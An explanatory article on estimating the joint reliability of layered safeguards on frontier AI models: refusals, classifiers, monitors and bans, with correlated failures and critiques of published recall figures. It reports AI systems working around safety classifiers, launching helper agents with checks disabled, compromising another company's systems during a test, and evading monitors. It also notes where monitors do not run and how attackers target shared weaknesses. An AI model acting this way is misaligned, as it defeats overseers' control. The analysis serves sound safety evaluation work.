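# Estimating the combined reliability of layered safeguards on frontier AI models

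## Layered safeguards and the meaning of combined reliability

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The companies that build these models expect some users to try to do harm with them, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, so they use several safeguards. They limit who may use the model, train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, and search past traffic for signs of abuse. Each safeguard in the set is a layer between a harmful request or action and its effect. Engineers use the term "defence in depth" for stacking imperfect layers so that one may catch what another misses.

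Combined reliability is how well the whole stack of safeguards works, and in 2026 the arguments for releasing two frontier models to the public depended on it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced a single underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5, which differs in having added safeguards, went to the general public. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

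### The layers a harmful request meets

Suppose that someone with no security credentials asks one of these models to write a working attack on a company's servers.

Access controls are the first layer. Ordinary Anthropic customers can use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which would answer more freely. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber capabilities for a trusted-access programme, in which organisations apply and individuals verify their identity. Vetting can fail through bad judgement or stolen identities, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists compromised trusted identities among the threats the company plans for.

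The next layer is the model itself, which developers train to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI also gave Astra a second, stricter setting for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Under that setting, the model declines most "dual-use" work, which is work that helps both defenders and attackers. People who want an answer anyway look for a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards.

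Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller, that run alongside the model. They scan the user's request, the model's output or both, and stop the exchange if it appears dangerous. Some act before the model has produced a word, so the layers don't run in a strict sequence. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Astra, a fast classifier first picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a "safety reasoner", a model trained for the purpose, then decides which responses to block. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track patterns in the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If those patterns point to harmful content, the system holds back the output until a further check is complete.

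Two successive stages count as two layers only if the second can catch what the first misses. OpenAI's safety reasoner examines only content that a first-tier classifier has flagged, so it spares harmless users a needless block but cannot catch a harmful exchange that the classifier missed. By contrast, the model itself can refuse a request that the classifiers would have passed. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers, in its words "to decorrelate our safeguards". The aim is to prevent a request that defeats one from defeating the other for the same reason. Separate training makes that more plausible, but only testing both together on the same requests could show how far it succeeded.

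If the request gets past all of this, the model writes the attack, and the remaining layers operate afterwards. Offline monitoring searches stored traffic for patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that are spread across many requests. If the evidence points to a particular account, the developer can restrict, suspend or ban it. OpenAI sends accounts that pass a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer.

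Last, the developer patches whatever failed. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the model's suspension. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. These late layers shorten the time a technique keeps working and limit how often one person can try, but a ban or a patch cannot take back an answer the attacker already has.

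### Layers against the model's own actions

A model that can break into computer systems may also do harm when nobody has asked it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as a second pathway to severe harm, separate from misuse, that exists inside the company during development as well as after release. OpenAI had in mind a recent case in which some of its agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test.

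The first layer is alignment training, which is meant to produce a model that respects security restrictions and stays within the task its user authorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer.

In monitoring, other AI systems check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working toward an answer. Astra's monitor runs while the model works and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something severe. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. It also says that the monitor does not run at all in one of its programming interfaces, which does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests in another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the work automatically.

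Containment limits what a misbehaving model can reach. It includes isolated networks, restrictions on outgoing traffic, and encryption of saved copies of the model. OpenAI also uses the phrase "defense in depth" for these controls on its research environment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September successors, reports that Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases launched helper agents with the checks switched off. These events made up less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored internally, and the company judged that they served the user's task rather than an independent goal. The figure covers only events that the monitoring caught, so the true rate may be higher. OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instruct it to attempt certain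 kinds of sabotage.

### Scoring a safeguard

The basic measure of a detector is its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. Its miss rate is the share it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. According to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, Astra with its safeguards switched on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Its recall was therefore 82.9%, its miss rate 17.1% and its false-positive rate 4.7%.

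Blocking more requests usually raises both recall and false positives. A system that blocked everything would have perfect recall but would be useless. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught only 66.2% of the harmful requests in SecureBio's test but allowed 99% of the benign ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and at release the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

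All of these figures depend on what the developer counts as harmful. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited use (such as ransomware), high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all prohibited requests and, for now, all high-risk dual use requests. They also block a large fraction of low-risk dual use requests as part of the safety margin, but Anthropic is not very concerned about those that get through. An outside tester who counted low-risk requests as harmful would report a higher miss rate for the same classifiers. Much of the disagreement is about uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools provide. A jailbreak that yields only what weaker public models already provide gives little uplift.

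Developers get many of their figures from red-teaming, an authorised attempt to defeat safeguards in order to measure or improve them. The simplest version runs a fixed list of hostile prompts and counts refusals. A harder version uses an adaptive attacker, who drops approaches that fail and builds on those that nearly work. OpenAI tested Astra both ways. For the fixed list, attacker programs wrote prompts meant to break earlier models, and half the prompts came from a program that had supplied no training data. In the adaptive test, automated attackers probed the model over several turns and adjusted their strategy to its answers.

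Both tests ran against the model without the classifiers that normally surround it, so, as OpenAI notes, they measure a single layer. Other red-teaming exercises tested the model together with its safeguards. In much of that work, the testers could see the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see, so their success rate may overstate what an ordinary attacker would achieve in the same time. It is a weaker guide to what an attacker could achieve over months.

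### Four quantities under one name

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that no single one of Fable 5's safety mechanisms is a perfect defence, but that the mechanisms "when combined make the model very difficult to misuse". Misuse succeeds only if every layer in its path fails on the same case, so the claim depends on the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. This rate cannot be calculated from the layers' separate miss rates alone. Two layers that each miss one harmful request in ten might together miss none, or as many as one in ten, depending on whether they miss the same ones.

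Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 similarly describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Difficulty has no unit, and a reader who wants a number could use at least four different measures.

1. **Per request:** the chance that one harmful request gets a harmful answer.
2. **Per attacker:** the chance that one determined person, free to rephrase, retry and open new accounts, eventually gets what they want.
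3. **Per period:** the chance that somebody finds a universal jailbreak within, say, six months. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests, so a single discovery can serve many attackers. Anthropic was reporting evidence of this kind when it said that an outside bounty programme had produced none in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial.
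4. **Expected harm per year:** the average damage to expect, given how many people try, how many succeed, how much uplift they gain and what they do with it.

A system can be very reliable when measured per request but unreliable when measured per attacker. If safeguards stop 99.9% of harmful requests and an attacker sends 1,000 of them, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, assuming each attempt has the same independent chance of success. An adaptive attacker would probably do better by learning from earlier attempts. Banning an account after 20 attempts lowers the chance of a success from that account to about 2%, without any change to the classifiers. But an attacker who can open 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, which brings the probability back to 63%.

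So the late layers can greatly change the per-attacker figure without changing the per-request figure. Anthropic's stated goal fits this. It thinks that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is likely impossible, and aims to make those that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Whether that works depends partly on how quickly the company notices a technique compared with how quickly it spreads, and a miss rate doesn't measure either speed.

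Published results mix per-request and per-attacker measures, sometimes within one document. OpenAI reports Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page) as 99.79%, averaged over single queries. Its adaptive jailbreak test allows the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all *n*. The first score is a per-request measure and the second is much closer to a per-attacker one, so a reader will learn very little by comparing the two percentages.

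The miss rate is an even less reliable guide to expected harm, which it can overstate or understate. In biology, OpenAI says it worries less about a single response that slips past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If that is right, the chance of disaster could be low even with a modest miss rate per request. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the company warns that a user can assemble a harmful operation from steps that are each permissible, spread over different sessions, accounts and tools. Each layer that judges requests one at a time could apply its own rules correctly, and have a measured miss rate close to zero, while the attack goes ahead.

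## How failure rates combine when layers share causes of failure

Suppose three layers can each stop an attack alone, and a developer runs the same 1,000 test attacks against each layer separately. The model answers 100 of the attacks instead of refusing them. A classifier that reads the user's input misses 50, and a classifier that reads the model's output misses 200. The miss rates are 10%, 5% and 20%.

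The quickest way to estimate the joint miss rate is to multiply the three layers' miss rates: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. By this product rule, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three layers. The rule is correct if the failures are independent, meaning that misses by some layers don't change the probability that another layer misses.

If nobody knows how the failures overlap, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 5%. An attack has to get past the input classifier to succeed, and only 50 of the 1,000 do, so the rate cannot be above 5%. It would be exactly 5% if the model and the output classifier also missed those 50, and zero if at least one of them stopped each of the 50. In *SAGE*, which proposes a control system for generative AI, Eslamimehr (2026) proves that the joint miss rate of any set of layers never exceeds the miss rate of the best layer. A developer who knows only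 the separate rates can therefore promise a joint miss rate of at most 5%, which the input classifier achieves alone. The other two layers may well stop most of the attacks it misses, but the separate rates don't prove it.

Miss rates can be multiplied without assuming independence if each rate after the first is measured only on attacks that got past the earlier layers. Suppose the model answers 20 of the 50 attacks that the input classifier passed, and the output classifier passes 12 of those 20. The joint miss rate is then 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 1.2%. The model misses 10% of all attacks but 40% of those that the input classifier missed, and this difference reflects the dependence between the two layers. Using 10% instead of 40% in the product would give the wrong joint miss rate.

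Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the product rule to a chatbot, using detection rates they chose for illustration. If the model refuses 60% of direct attacks, the input classifier catches 70% and the output filter catches 50%, then 6% get through. The same layers let through 42% of attacks that hide a hostile instruction in a document the system retrieves, because the document never reaches the input classifier. A layer protects only against attacks that reach it, so each class of attack needs its own calculation.

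### From a correlation to a joint miss rate

For two layers, the correlation between their failures is the only extra number needed to replace the assumption of independence. For any attack, let F<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the first layer misses it and 0 otherwise, and define F<sub>2</sub> the same way for the second layer. The average of F<sub>1</sub> over all attacks is the first layer's miss rate, p<sub>1</sub>, and the average of F<sub>2</sub> is the second layer's, p<sub>2</sub>. The product F<sub>1</sub>F<sub>2</sub> is 1 only when both layers miss the attack, so its average is the joint miss rate.

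The covariance of F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> is, by definition, that average minus p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging gives:

joint miss rate = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

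When the correlation ρ between two layers' failures is zero, their joint miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. With miss rates of 10% for the model and 5% for the input classifier, the joint rate is 0.5%. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises it to 1.8%.

The better the individual layers are, the more a claim about the whole stack depends on the correlation between their failures being close to zero. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their failures were independent, but 0.21% with a correlation of 0.2, about 21 times as much. This factor grows as the layers improve because the combined miss rate under independence falls with the square of the individual miss rate, while the amount added by correlation falls roughly in proportion to it.

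Correlations between failures are also easy to misread, because the correlation can reach 1 only if the two layers have equal miss rates. For the model and the input classifier, the highest possible value is 0.69, which occurs when every attack that the classifier misses also gets past the model. At that value, the model adds no protection beyond the classifier's, though a reader might assume that it adds some because the correlation is below 1.

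With three layers, knowing all the pairwise correlations is not enough to determine the joint miss rate. Suppose there are four equally common attacks, and one layer misses attacks 1 and 2, another misses 1 and 3, and the last misses 1 and 4. Each layer misses 50% of attacks, and any two layers both miss 25%, the rate expected if they failed independently, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet attack 1 gets past all three layers, so the joint miss rate is 25%, while the product rule gives 12.5%. If the last layer missed attacks 2 and 3 instead, the correlations would still be zero, but no attack would get past all three layers.

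### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who build redundant hardware often treat common-cause failures, in which a single cause defeats several layers at once, as a separate category. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

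Layered AI safeguards can share many causes of failure. Eslamimehr lists shared training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure. Darapaneni and colleagues add language, since if the input classifier cannot parse Telugu written in another alphabet, the output classifier probably can't either. They also warn that an input that fools one model may fool a judge model from the same provider.

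Suppose that some common cause defeats all three layers in 1% of attacks, and that in the other 99% the layers fail independently at 10%, 5% and 20%. The joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times the product, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Eslamimehr's general version, with γ for the largest share of cases that the common cause could affect, is:

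joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the separate miss rates)

The separate rates in this formula apply when the common cause is absent. A test on a full range of attacks would also count failures from the common cause in each layer's rate. If 10%, 5% and 20% came from such a test, the joint miss rate would be 1.07%, so the distinction hardly matters in this example.

Under this formula, the common cause limits what extra layers can achieve. A fourth layer that misses 10% of attacks would cut the product-rule figure from 0.1% to 0.01%. If the common cause defeats the new layer too, the joint miss rate falls only from 1.10% to 1.01%. Eslamimehr concludes that adding layers cannot justify certifying a joint miss rate below γ. A developer that wants to certify 0.5% when γ is 1% has to reduce γ, because improving the layers' separate miss rates would not be enough.

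This limit applies only to layers that share the weakness. If the fourth layer were immune to the common cause and failed independently of the others, it would reduce the failure rate from 1.1% to 0.11%. Eslamimehr therefore argues for using different vendors, training data and types of signal across the layers. The argument is sound, but a classifier from a different vendor is not necessarily immune, because two vendors may train on similar examples of attacks.

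Reliability engineers usually model common causes of failure with Fleming's beta factor, β. They split each component's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause failures, which take down the whole redundant group. β is the common-cause share. If two identical pumps each fail to start 1% of the time and β is 5%, both fail together in about 0.06% of attempts, six times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

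According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default common-cause model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. Typical values of β are about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. The beta factor fits layers of unequal quality poorly. If each layer's overall failure rate includes the 1% common cause, that cause accounts for a tenth of the AI model's misses, a fifth of the input classifier's and a twentieth of the output classifier's, so the stack has no single β.

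Engineers often have to set β by judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital control systems in nuclear power plants, uses a scoring method that goes back to Humphreys. Engineers grade the system from A to E on eight factors, add up the points for those grades and divide the total by 51,000. All As, the worst result, give a β of 0.3, and all Es give 0.001. The method is more structured than choosing β outright, but the grades are still judgements.

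Engineers rely on judgement because they lack data. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the more detailed alpha-factor model, which specifies what fraction of failures involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. It notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about these fractions. Developers of AI safeguards have a similar problem, but they would be unwise to borrow the 1% to 10% range, because it describes ordinary equipment failures, whereas an attacker looks for weaknesses that several layers share.

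### Hard cases

Layers can fail together even if they share no designer, data or code, because some cases are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved this for N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method copied an idea that had worked for hardware, but hardware parts often fail through physical wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that independent wear-out does not imply independent design faults.

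Eckhardt and Lee start with a population of programmers who could write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would get x wrong, which is a measure of how hard x is. If two programmers are a random sample from this population, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)<sup>2</sup>. Averaging over all inputs gives the rate at which the two programs fail together:

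average of θ<sup>2</sup> = (average of θ)<sup>2</sup> + variance of θ

The product rule predicts that two programs will both fail at a rate equal to the square of the average failure probability. The actual rate is higher by the variance of that probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than the product rule predicts, even if their programmers worked entirely apart.

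The excess can be large. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, and the other 99% cause no failures. An average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. The product rule predicts that two programs will both fail on 0.0025% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.25%, a hundred times higher.

The three safeguards could behave in the same way. Divide the 1,000 attacks into 900 easy ones and 100 hard ones, and let the layers fail independently within each group:

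| Attacks | Share of all attacks | Model misses | Input classifier misses | Output classifier misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 2% | 15% | 0.015% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 32% | 65% | 11.4% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1.16% |

The layers' overall miss rates are the same as before, and no single cause defeats all the layers at once. But the joint miss rate is nearly twelve times the product of the individual rates. It is also close to the 1.1% that came from a 1% common cause, so a developer could not tell from the joint rate alone whether it needs to remove a shared flaw or use a layer that is good at stopping the hard attacks.

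The joint miss rate also depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers can change. If they learn to send only the hard kind, the rate rises from 1.2% to 11.4%, even though the layers themselves have not changed. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, which is reasonable for much ordinary software but not for safeguards under attack.

Improving every layer against the same test cases can make the product rule even less accurate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies how debugging makes individual software versions more reliable but may make them less diverse. Suppose that developers fix every miss on the easy attacks in the table and none on the hard ones. The layers' miss rates fall to 5.5%, 3.2% and 6.5%, and their product falls to about 0.011%. The actual joint miss rate falls only from 1.16% to 1.14%, which is about 100 times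 the new product.

Using different development methods can reduce the overlap. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The probability that two such programs both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus the covariance between the two measures of difficulty, which can be negative.

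Suppose half of the attacks concern biology and half concern cybersecurity. If the model misses 20% of the biology attacks, the input classifier misses 10% of the cybersecurity attacks, and neither misses anything else, their overall miss rates are 10% and 5%, but they never miss the same attack. If the classifier's misses are instead 10% of the biology attacks, and the two fail independently within biology, both miss 1% of all attacks. That is twice the 0.5% found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

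Researchers have recently applied these models to AI safety. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) applies them to checks on the actions of AI agents, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes most of the overlap between jailbreak defences to differences in difficulty.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

It took an experiment to find out whether the excess was large enough to matter in real programs. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any reference books, as separate companies might.

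Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. The tests differed for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

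Six of the 27 programs never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, and all were correct on more than 99%. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, the probability of eight or more independent failures on one input would be about two in ten billion.

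Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem they had studied, according to their conclusion as quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog. Many of the programmers were undergraduates with only a few months of work experience, and the single anti-missile problem might have had unusually hard spots. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The result shows that a reliability estimate has to include dependent errors, though several versions may still do better than one.

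Two recent studies found the same pattern in programs written by AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. It found 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected under independence, and some clusters of failures crossed programming languages and agent systems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covered 224 problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs from different models achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independence would have given, compared with less than 30% for groups from a single model. Both studies measured program failures on test inputs, so their results can't be used to estimate the correlation between failures of classifiers facing an attacker, but they do make independence a poor default assumption.

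Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot confirm the independence assumed by the product rule when the combined failure rate is very low. People use the rule to calculate such rates from moderate ones because they can't measure the very low rates directly. Butler and Finelli also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

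### Layers that block alone and layers that must agree

The calculations so far for the three safeguards assume that any layer can block an attack on its own. In a cascade, such as Astra's fast classifier and safety reasoner, the second layer checks only what the first has flagged, and the system blocks an exchange only if both layers flag it.

If two detectors with recalls of 95% and 85% fail independently and either can block alone, they miss 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%, of harmful cases, so their combined recall is 99.25%. In a cascade, the first detector flags 95% of harmful cases and the second confirms 85% of those, so the combined recall is 0.95 × 0.85, or 80.75%, which is lower than the recall of either detector alone.

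The second calculation is exact if the 85% was measured on cases that the first detector flagged, because that figure then already reflects any dependence between the two. If the 85% was measured on all harmful cases, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 80% to 85%. A cascade misses a case if either detector misses it, so its recall is highest when the second detector misses every case that the first misses. When each detector can block alone, the same overlap gives the lowest combined recall, 95%.

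In return, a cascade has fewer false positives. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests, independently, a system in which either can block alone will block 9.75% of those requests, but a cascade will block only 0.25%. For the three safeguards at the start, requiring all of them to flag a request before the system blocks it would raise the joint miss rate from 0.1% to 31.6%, even with independent failures. Each safeguard's own miss rate is the same in both arrangements, so estimating the joint rate also requires knowing how the layers connect.

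*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), which proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots, shows this trade-off in a simulation of four of the layers. At least one layer flagged 72.9% of 716 hostile scenarios, but the layers also flagged 13.8% of harmless ones. Requiring corroboration before blocking, such as agreement from another layer or repeated flags within a conversation, cut wrongful blocks to 2.9% of harmless scenarios. The system then immediately blocked only 29.3% of hostile scenarios, so its recall depends on whether we count flags or immediate blocks. In the full design, the remaining flagged cases would go to further checks that the simulation did not include.

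### Assumed correlations

CivicShield also estimates combined reliability using an assumed correlation between layers. Patil considers an attack spread over several turns of a conversation that faces four of the layers, and estimates from the literature that it would get past them individually 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of the time. If the layers failed independently, the attack would get past all four 0.045% of the time. Patil recognises that three of these layers depend on understanding the same language and may fail together, and so adds a correlation factor, ρ. The reported success rate is then 0.8% when ρ is 0.3, 3.5% when it is 0.5 and 8.2% when it is 0.7.

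This ρ is not the correlation in the two-layer formula. It moves the answer from the product of the four rates (when ρ is 0) to the rate of the worst layer (when ρ is 1):

combined rate = (product)<sup>1 − ρ</sup> × (worst layer's rate)<sup>ρ</sup>

The formula should not use the worst layer's failure rate as its end point. If any layer can block alone, the stack is still as good as its best layer even when failures overlap completely. The best layer here misses 5%, so the reported 8.2% is impossible under the paper's own assumptions. The reported figures also don't match the formula, which gives about 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3% with 30% as the worst layer's rate.

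The 5% failure rate for human reviewers causes a separate problem. Patil justifies it by saying that reviewers catch most flagged cases. If reviewers see only what the automated layers flag, this part of the system is a cascade, and multiplying by 5% is a mistake. If the three automated layers fail independently, 0.9% of attacks would get past all of them and never reach a reviewer, which is already 20 times the 0.045% estimate. If reviewers also have the final say on flagged cases and wrongly release 5% of them, about 5.9% of attacks would succeed.

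Even with these errors corrected, an assumed correlation could support only a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the estimate depends on a value nobody has measured. In Patil's table, the estimate rises about 180-fold as ρ goes from 0 to 0.7, so the assumption about ρ largely determines the result. Patil labels the middle row "Conservative realistic", but the table contains no evidence for choosing one row over another, and Patil says the estimates need empirical validation. Eckhardt and Lee had already questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could capture failures that vary from input to input.

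Patil's simulation is a partial check. It includes 416 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, all of them single messages rather than long conversations. The best layer alone missed 29.1% of them, and the combined system missed 28.8%. This high combined miss rate comes mostly from weak layers rather than correlation. Only one other layer caught any of these requests, and it caught 16.8%, so the combined system would still have missed about 24% if the layers had failed independently.

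## Published figures for single layers and whole safeguard systems

OpenAI and Anthropic publish measured rates for their safeguards, but most describe one layer, tested alone on its own set of examples. OpenAI publishes more of these rates, including recall figures for monitors and refusal scores for models in its system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models. Anthropic explains in detail what the classifiers should block in its posts on Fable 5, but it gives a miss rate for only one known technique.

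OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's posts on Fable 5 do not give a joint miss rate for a whole safeguard stack that explicitly allows for dependence between layers. This finding does not cover Anthropic's system cards, its ASL-3 safeguards report of May 2025 or its papers on Constitutional Classifiers (classifiers trained from written rules about permitted and forbidden content). It also does not cover the safety reports of Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. A few tests ran several layers together, and their results come closest to such a rate.

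### The two-stage monitor in ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, could browse the web and operate other software for its user. OpenAI chose to treat it as highly capable in biology and placed a two-stage monitor around it, similar to the later one for Astra. A topic classifier passes biology-related content to a reasoning monitor, which decides whether it belongs to a forbidden category. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

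OpenAI tested the two stages separately. It tested the topic classifier on a sample resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels marking which items were about biology. It set the threshold for a recall of at least 95%, and the measured recall was 96.0%. It tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult set, which biology experts labelled by hand. Some examples were jailbreaks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor, and others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The monitor's recall on this set was 83.8%.

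OpenAI doesn't describe the monitor's test set as content that the classifier had flagged, so the monitor's recall is not conditional on the classifier's. The two recalls also measure different things. The classifier recognised 96.0% of all biology content as biology, and most of that content was presumably harmless. An attacker who disguises a request so that it doesn't look like biology might get past the classifier much more than 4% of the time. The monitor recognised 83.8% of dangerous content as dangerous, which probably understates its recall on ordinary misuse, because OpenAI picked cases on which an earlier monitor had failed.

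If both figures held for the same set of dangerous requests, the two stages together would catch between 79.8% and 83.8% of them, whatever the dependence between the stages, because the system blocks a request only when both flag it. Dependence has little effect here because the first stage misses so few requests. The mismatch between the test sets matters far more, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the classifier's recall on disguised requests.

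One column of OpenAI's results gives both stages a "system reliability" above 99.9% without defining the term. It may mean the share of time that the component runs without a technical fault. It cannot mean the share of dangerous content stopped, which was 83.8% for the monitor.

OpenAI also tested the model without the monitor. The model responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 96.9% of a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic. A safe response could be a refusal or an answer too general to act on. OpenAI points out that the other safeguards are needed for the remaining prompts, which were 12.1% of those from the red-teamers.

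The model and the monitor can each stop an answer alone, so their joint miss rate depends heavily on how often they fail on the same prompts. If the two-stage monitor caught 80% of the red-teamers' prompts, the joint miss rate would be 2.4% assuming independence, but could be anywhere from zero to 12.1% without that assumption. OpenAI doesn't report testing the monitor on only the prompts that the model answered unsafely, which could have narrowed that range.

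There are also reasons to expect some overlap in the layers' failures. OpenAI used the same classification of biological threats to train the model's refusals and to build the monitor, so a dangerous topic wrongly classed as low-risk could pass both. FAR.AI, an outside organisation that tested the agent, found three weaknesses that defeated some layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made that monitoring a potential single point of failure.

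OpenAI wrote that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals "and all layers of system protection". This overstates the protection the monitor adds, because an attacker has to fool only one of its two stages. The classifier checks the message, the tool calls and the answer, so it has several chances to catch the exchange, but a disguise that works on the message may well work on the answer too.

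### End-to-end recall for GPT-5.6

A year later, OpenAI measured the two stages together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, of which Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest, and gives what it calls the end-to-end performance of the monitor:

| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on model output | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

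Both stages were running, so these figures already include any dependence between the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor, and there is no need to multiply separate rates for each stage. The test set combined borderline and plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. The set was fixed, so no attacker adapted to the monitor during the test.

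The 83.8% reported in 2025 and the 94.8% reported in 2026 measure different things, so the rise doesn't show progress. The 2025 figure was for the reasoning monitor alone, on a set that included its predecessor's failures, while the 2026 figure is for the whole monitor on a different mix. OpenAI describes the 2026 reasoning monitor as comparable to the one for GPT-5.5, the previous model.

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but it probably means that the monitor caught the case in the prompt, the output, or both. It can't be an average of the other two columns, because it is higher than either in both rows. If this reading is right, and if all three columns describe the same cases, the table is enough to work out how far the two checks fail together.

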